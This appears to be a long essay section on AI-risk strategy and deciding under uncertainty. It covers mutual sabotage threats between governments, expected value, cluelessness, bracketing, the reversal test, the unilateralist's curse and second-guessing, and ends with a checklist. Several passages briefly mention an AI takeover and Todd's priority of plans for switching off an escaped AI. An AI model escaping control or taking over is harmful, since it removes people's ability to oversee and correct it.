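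Barnett and Scher are unsure whether the scenario would be stable. Each country would have to notice and respond to a rival's secret dash to superintelligence before the rival could complete it. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what the companies were doing. They suggest making the situation safer through monitoring agreements like the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory, and cuts in AI infrastructure like the naval cuts agreed in Washington in 1922. With enough such changes, countries would be closer to a joint halt than to a standoff. Even then, a country that no longer feared its rivals might still rush to build superintelligence for the money.

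Researchers connected with RAND have since proposed ways to make threats less necessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making AI infrastructure and the systems around it more resilient. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while projects remain vulnerable. Resilience can calm both sides if neither then has to strike first to survive. But if it protects only the project that frightens the rival, the rival may attack before the protection is finished. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

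### Each side is defending itself

Rehman and his co-authors call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the country trying to dominate the world is the aggressor. That is a reasonable moral distinction, but whether the threat lowers the risk depends on whether the rival yields, and the rival may not see itself as the aggressor.

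In 1962, Khrushchev could say that his missiles protected Cuba, which the United States had helped exiles to invade the year before. Washington saw them as preparation for an attack, although it had its own missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. Governments could easily disagree in the same way about AI. CAIS AF, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, based its advice to the US government on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. An American official might read that as a plan for keeping the peace, while a Chinese official might read it as a plan to stay ahead and threaten anyone who tries to catch up. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

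Suppose that two governments each regard the other's AI project as the danger. Each makes a threat that carries a 5% risk and expects the other to yield half the time, so each calculates that it is cutting the total risk from 20% to 14.5%. But the two threats together carry a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If being threatened also makes both governments more stubborn, so that the chance of either yielding is only 20%, the total risk is

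0.0975 + 0.9025 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.242, or 24.2%.

Neither government wanted more risk, and both did the arithmetic correctly, but each left out the other's threat and overestimated how well its own would work. A government can partly correct for this by asking whether it would give up its project if a rival made the same threat. If it would refuse, it needs a good reason to expect the rival to give in.

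## How to judge an action whose effects run both ways

The two governments that threatened each other both calculated correctly, but each relied on a guess about how its rival would react. Someone judging a safety measure, a pause or a new AI company usually has to make a similar guess. Philosophers and economists have several methods for such cases, and each has a weakness that matters more when the stakes are existential.

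### Expected value, and when to investigate first

Suppose biologists discover what makes a virus spread easily. Publishing the discovery might help people who make vaccines, or it might help someone build a worse virus. To find the expected value of publishing, the biologists multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. If there is a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which favours publishing. But an action that will probably help can still have a negative expected value. If there is a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm, the expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

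The biologists could first ask a panel of experts and publish only if the panel approves. If the panel is right 80% of the time, the expected value doubles to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. In general, if the action has a chance *p* of helping and the investigation is right with probability *q*, then acting at once is worth 2*p* − 1 and following the investigation is worth *p* + *q* − 1. The gain is *q* − *p*, so an investigation is worthwhile only if it is more reliable than one's existing judgement. Waiting may also reduce the action's value. For an investigation that is right 80% of the time, the last column of the table shows how much of its value the action could lose before acting at once would be better.

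| Chance that the action helps | Value of acting now | Value of investigating first | Loss from waiting that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.31 | 94% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 9% |

The closer the odds are to even, the more an investigation is worth. But people often put the odds that an action will help at 51% because nobody knows how to investigate it reliably. If the best available study is right only 55% of the time, investigating first is worth 0.06. It also matters whether the action can be undone. The biologists can't take back what they publish, but a charity can make a small grant, see what happens and stop, so the first grant is itself an investigation.

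The method has a deeper weakness, which *Unintended Consequences* describes in a model of how people learn what causes what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that someone who decides whether to explore in this way relies on current beliefs, and is certain that the truth is among the possibilities those beliefs allow. This remains so however often surprises have forced that person to abandon earlier beliefs. One remedy is to estimate the chance *x* that the action will produce a surprise, and to put some value *v* on outcomes nobody has thought of. The action is then worth

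(1 − *x*) × expected value + *x* × *v*.

If the biologists set *v* at −1, publishing immediately has negative value once *x* exceeds about 17%. They can raise *x* each time something surprises them, but they have very little evidence for *v*, because it is the value of outcomes they can't describe.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Some philosophers think unforeseen effects make it impossible to know whether any action does good. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay changes other people's journeys by a few seconds, so some of them conceive a different child that day, and everything that child does is then an effect of the help. The number of people affected grows with each generation. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be plus 1 or minus 1, the total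 will typically be around 100 in one direction or the other, which could easily outweigh the good of one safe crossing. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking on.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities deserve the same probability, so they add nothing to the expected value of helping, and helping is better because she crosses safely.

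This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejects it, as many others do, because without restrictions it contradicts itself. It gives a book you haven't seen a one-in-two chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one-in-ten chance if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that nobody can do without some version of it, since even doctors rely on one when they interpret a test result. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

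Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects are systematically better than another's, other reasons to think they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and they aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Research on RLHF raises the same difficulty. It gave safety researchers years of experience and helped start a commercial rush, and nothing suggests that the two effects balance.

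In such cases Greaves considers replacing a single probability with the set of all probabilities the evidence allows. The person choosing then needs a rule for cases where the best action depends on which probability they use. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, which permits almost anything controversial. On a strict rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set, which may forbid every option. Greaves prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but it gives no more help in making them. She also doubts how deep the problem is, since choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to make those decisions.

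### Leaving out what nobody can weigh

A common response is to ignore the effects that leave one clueless and decide on the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this into a formal theory. They compare a donation for bednets with a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 otherwise. If the donor chooses the wish, the chance of depletion is 30%, and the total is

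1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

If the donor chooses bednets, their effect on population could put the chance of depletion anywhere from 30% to 80%, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to −60. Bednets have the higher total only if the chance is below 36%, and the donor cannot tell whether it is. Under bracketing, the donor leaves out the future for both options, compares 10 with 1, and buys bednets.

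Bracketing has two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor considers each affected person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and decides based on the rest. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for which the comparison is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version, because the bottom-up one can recommend an option that is worse however the world turns out. They think bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. That wouldn't rule out work on existential risk, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive now. But it would remove one of the main arguments for prioritising that work, which is the number of people who could live later.

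Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote that paper, has since defended a more drastic conclusion in *Cluelessness* (2026). The argument has three premises. First, a purely impartial reason to prefer one action requires grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner, who could add up every consequence, would rate it higher. Second, nobody has such grounds if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across all of time is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone never favours one action over another, although other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still count.

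Critics reply that the effects nobody has thought of should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one such effect ought to change what we expect of the others, so we have no reason to assume an exact balance. Another reply is that hunches only need to be slightly better than chance. He answers that nobody has direct evidence that they are, since no one has checked a hunch about the very long run.

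His argument concerns the total value of everything that follows from an action. Whether an action makes an existential catastrophe less likely is a narrower question, and a somewhat easier one, because answering it doesn't require judging how good the distant future would be. But DiGiovanni thinks people are also unaware of much that determines whether an action steers the world towards or away from an outcome such as an AI takeover, and Bostrom's nanotechnology example supports him.

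The competition to refute the argument drew 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced the winners in *Results*. Elliott Thornley won with an essay arguing that some comparisons are possible even when nobody can name a probability. An example with invented numbers shows how. A foundation must choose one of three grants without knowing whether faster or slower AI development would be safer:

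| | If faster is safer | If slower is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for speed | 10 | −2 |
| Campaign for delay | −2 | 10 |
| Modest project that helps either way | 3 | 3 |

Whatever probability the foundation gives to "faster is safer", one of the campaigns has an expected value of at least 4, so the modest project is never the best choice. Tossing a coin between the campaigns is worth 4 on average in both columns, so it beats the modest project either way. The foundation can rule out the project, then, while remaining clueless about the campaigns. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought it gave weak support to the remaining options, because an action can be the best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another.

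Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the yes-or-no verdict with one of degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Applied to the donations, it gives (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, where a value below −1 would mean that the bednets were worse across the whole range. The formula favours the wish fairly strongly, whereas bracketing favours the bednets. Because the methods can disagree, someone who uses them to avoid picking an arbitrary probability may still have to pick a method arbitrarily.

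The judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. That is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton had written *Bracketing Cluelessness* with him.

### Why the present level should be best

Some people think that both faster and slower AI development would be dangerous. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to challenge such a view. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Most quantities could take many values, and a small change in either direction would make things worse at only a few of them. Someone who can't give an explanation may just be attached to the way things are.

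People do have such attachments. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a very reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60% chose to keep what they had and 6% chose the second group's supply. In the second group, 58% chose to keep what they had and 6% chose the more reliable supply.

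There are good ways to meet the challenge. One is to show that some process has kept the quantity near its best level, as evolution has done with the size of the human heart. No such process sets the speed of AI development, which depends on competition and investment. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, finds it implausible that the best speed is the fastest the economy allows. Another is to show that the disruption of changing the level would outweigh the benefit, which is a reasonable argument for Americans to keep using feet and pounds. A third is to show that the change risks a very large loss for a small possible gain.

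Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who oppose a change because of the disruption it would cause. Their example involves poisoned drinking water, but the test also applies to AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and a government pays for better algorithms to keep AI development at its old speed. Years later the factories reopen, and development is about to become faster than it ever was. Someone who thinks the old speed was best should now want the government to slow development back down to it. Someone who would let the speed rise doesn't object to faster development as such, and should explain what was wrong with speeding it up in the first place.

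The reversal test shows that the present level is probably not the best, but not whether to raise or lower it. Whether to speed up or slow down AI development depends on how quickly preparation reduces the danger and how large the other risks are. The test is also less useful for big changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because it is no great coincidence if the best level lies within a wide range. It doesn't apply to a choice with no intermediate options, such as whether the biologists should publish.

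### When one optimist is enough

Now suppose five laboratories have independently made the discovery about the virus. Publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates the value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory would mistakenly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that all five decide not to publish is 0.841⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 58%. With 20 laboratories, it would be 97%.

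Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone involved wants only the common good. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

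Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They suggest three ways to follow it. The laboratories could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each could correct its own estimate, because a laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish has probably made the largest error. Or they could agree to defer to the group, for example by voting. The table applies some rules of this kind to the harmful discovery and to a helpful one with a true value of +1.

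| Rule | Harmful discovery gets published | Helpful discovery gets published |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may publish | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Any may publish, but only if its estimate is above 0.8 | 17% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Publish if the average estimate is above zero | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging the estimates works best, and giving every laboratory a veto would suppress most helpful discoveries. But the table covers only independent errors. If all five laboratories rely on the same mistaken paper, they will tend to be wrong together, and neither a vote nor an average will help much.

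A principle of conformity may also stop people who are right when everyone else is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The case for it is strongest when one person's action is enough to cause the effect, nobody can reverse it, and the possible harm is much greater than the possible good. Publishing how to make a virus more dangerous meets all three conditions, while publishing an unpopular argument usually meets none of them, because others can reply.

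Founding an AI company is somewhere in between. Many people might consider whether another careful company would make the race safer, and if even one capable group decides it would, the company will exist. So the founders' sincere belief that they will make things safer is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who wanted more risk could exploit this without deceiving anybody, by finding the most optimistic group and funding it.

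### Acting for the sake of the reaction

*Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Olle Häggström, 2014) quotes an example of second-guessing from chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Second-guessing means arguing for promoting a dangerous technology because of the reaction it will provoke. The example extends the case for rushing nanotechnology to any dangerous technology. In this example, serious preparation begins only when much of society takes the technology seriously, which happens only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer and leaves more time to prepare, so it should start immediately.

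Suppose a project would take 30 years if it started now, but only 20 if it started in 15 years. If people begin preparing only when the project starts, starting now gives them 30 years to prepare instead of 20, although the technology arrives 5 years sooner. This argument for starting now fails if campaigners could get preparation going within 5 years without the project, because waiting would then give people at least as much time. It also fails if the early years of preparation are of little use. Amodei's claim that the AI models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones is a reason to think those years might be of little use.

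A large research effort may be necessary before people prepare, but it isn't sufficient. Todd estimates that more than 100,000 people are working to advance AI, while only thousands work full-time on measures like the ones he recommends. Someone who had promoted AI research to encourage preparation would have got far more research than preparation.

Bostrom has doubts about such reasoning. A message that enters politics "will bounce around like a pinball", he writes, and its effects may have little to do with what the sender intended. He also thinks there may be a moral case against second-guessing, because people who try to outwit one another waste time and energy and make it harder for anyone to find out what others think or to be believed.

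Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that if everyone says only what they consider strategically best, nobody will be able to tell what anyone believes to be right. He calls this a nightmare scenario. The danger is practical as well as moral, because the other methods in this section depend on honest reports. For example, averaging estimates from five laboratories is useless if each has adjusted its estimate to influence the others.

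Häggström had a personal reason to welcome Bostrom's argument. He had worked on projects aimed at creating artificial general intelligence, although he thought slower progress would usually be safer. He could have defended this work by saying it would make people prepare. He preferred to say that his involvement might increase the share of AI researchers who cared about controlling AI, and admitted that he might be deluding himself.

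In a reading group on Bostrom's book, recorded in *Superintelligence 27*, a commenter suggested promoting robotics, because visible progress there would make the public take the risks of AI more seriously. The commenter recognised that this would exploit a misconception, since robots have little to do with the main danger. Greater awareness might also attract more developers, and less careful ones. Hoping that AI failures will serve as warnings is also a form of second-guessing, and those failures would harm people.

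Nobody can ignore reactions entirely, because laws and agreements exist to produce them. A useful test is whether a plan would still work if everyone knew the reason for it. Irving's proposal that a company should pause, then resume only if its rivals don't pause too, would pass because it works only if the rivals know about it. The robotics plan would fail because people who learned why someone was promoting robots would discount the evidence they seemed to provide.

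### Two ways to act under doubt

People who work on AI risk have to act before philosophers settle these arguments. Todd looks for actions that help, or at least do no harm, on many views of the problem. He then picks the ones that are most neglected relative to how much good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He prefers not to rely on a contested position, such as that America must race China or that everyone must stop. His 11 priorities include outside tests of what AI models can do, better security at AI companies, plans for switching off an escaped AI, and monitoring wastewater for new viruses. He also wants people to work out the details of an international slowdown now, so that governments can use them if they want one.

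The method works best when the contested plans could do as much harm as good. If a campaign is worth 10 when its supporters are right and −10 when they are wrong, its expected value reaches 1 only if they have a 55% chance of being right. A project worth 1 either way is therefore better for anyone who can't defend a figure above 55%. But the foundation with three grants would do better by tossing a coin than by choosing the project that helps on both views. A project that helps on many views may help very little, so the size of the benefit still matters.

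Todd's list also depends on whose views he counts. He looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and they may share the same mistakes. His first priority is to speed up research on aligning and controlling AI, which Nielsen believes helps bring dangerous power into the world sooner. On Nielsen's view, monitoring wastewater is much safer. Todd writes that any of his priorities could easily make things worse and that "Anyone who’s confident what they’re doing is helpful is wrong," and he lists improving the list itself as his last priority.

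Another way to consider many views is the imaginary parliament that Bostrom recommends to people unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for a theory with a 10% chance of being right can then win on the issues most important to that theory by conceding everything else. The drawback is that someone has to assign the seats, which requires probabilities that are hard to defend under cluelessness.

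Karnofsky carries on with AI safety work while admitting that it may turn out to be harmful. He thinks the odds of doing good over the very long run are barely better than even, but largely accepts that one can be more confident about the next 20 to 50 years. Judging the work by its effects over those decades is close to bracketing, since it leaves out the distant effects that nobody can weigh. If the stakes are equal on both sides, the expected value at odds of 60 to 40 is ten times that at 51 to 49.

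The two approaches are compatible, since Todd's is a way to choose an action and Karnofsky's is a way to be honest about it afterwards. But admitting that one's work may be harmful affects the risk only if it changes what one does. A researcher who takes the admission seriously would decide in advance what evidence would justify stopping, and would prefer projects that can be stopped.

### A checklist

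Someone with a plan that might raise or lower existential risk could go through these steps in order:

1. Write down which risk the plan is meant to reduce, and what would happen without it.
2. Ask which of its effects a person who wanted more risk would pay to enlarge, and estimate that effect before any other.
3. Give the estimate as a range, and work out the value at which the plan would start to do more harm than good.
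4. If that value lies inside the range, look for a study or a small trial that could narrow it, and compare what you would learn with what you would lose by waiting.
5. If the plan is to leave things as they are, explain why more and less would both be worse.
6. If others could have done the same thing and haven't, find out why. If nobody could undo it, collect independent estimates and go by their average.
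7. If the plan depends on how people will react, ask whether it would still work if they knew the reason for it.
8. If the answer is still unclear, prefer a version that does a worthwhile amount of good on several views, and decide now what would make you stop.
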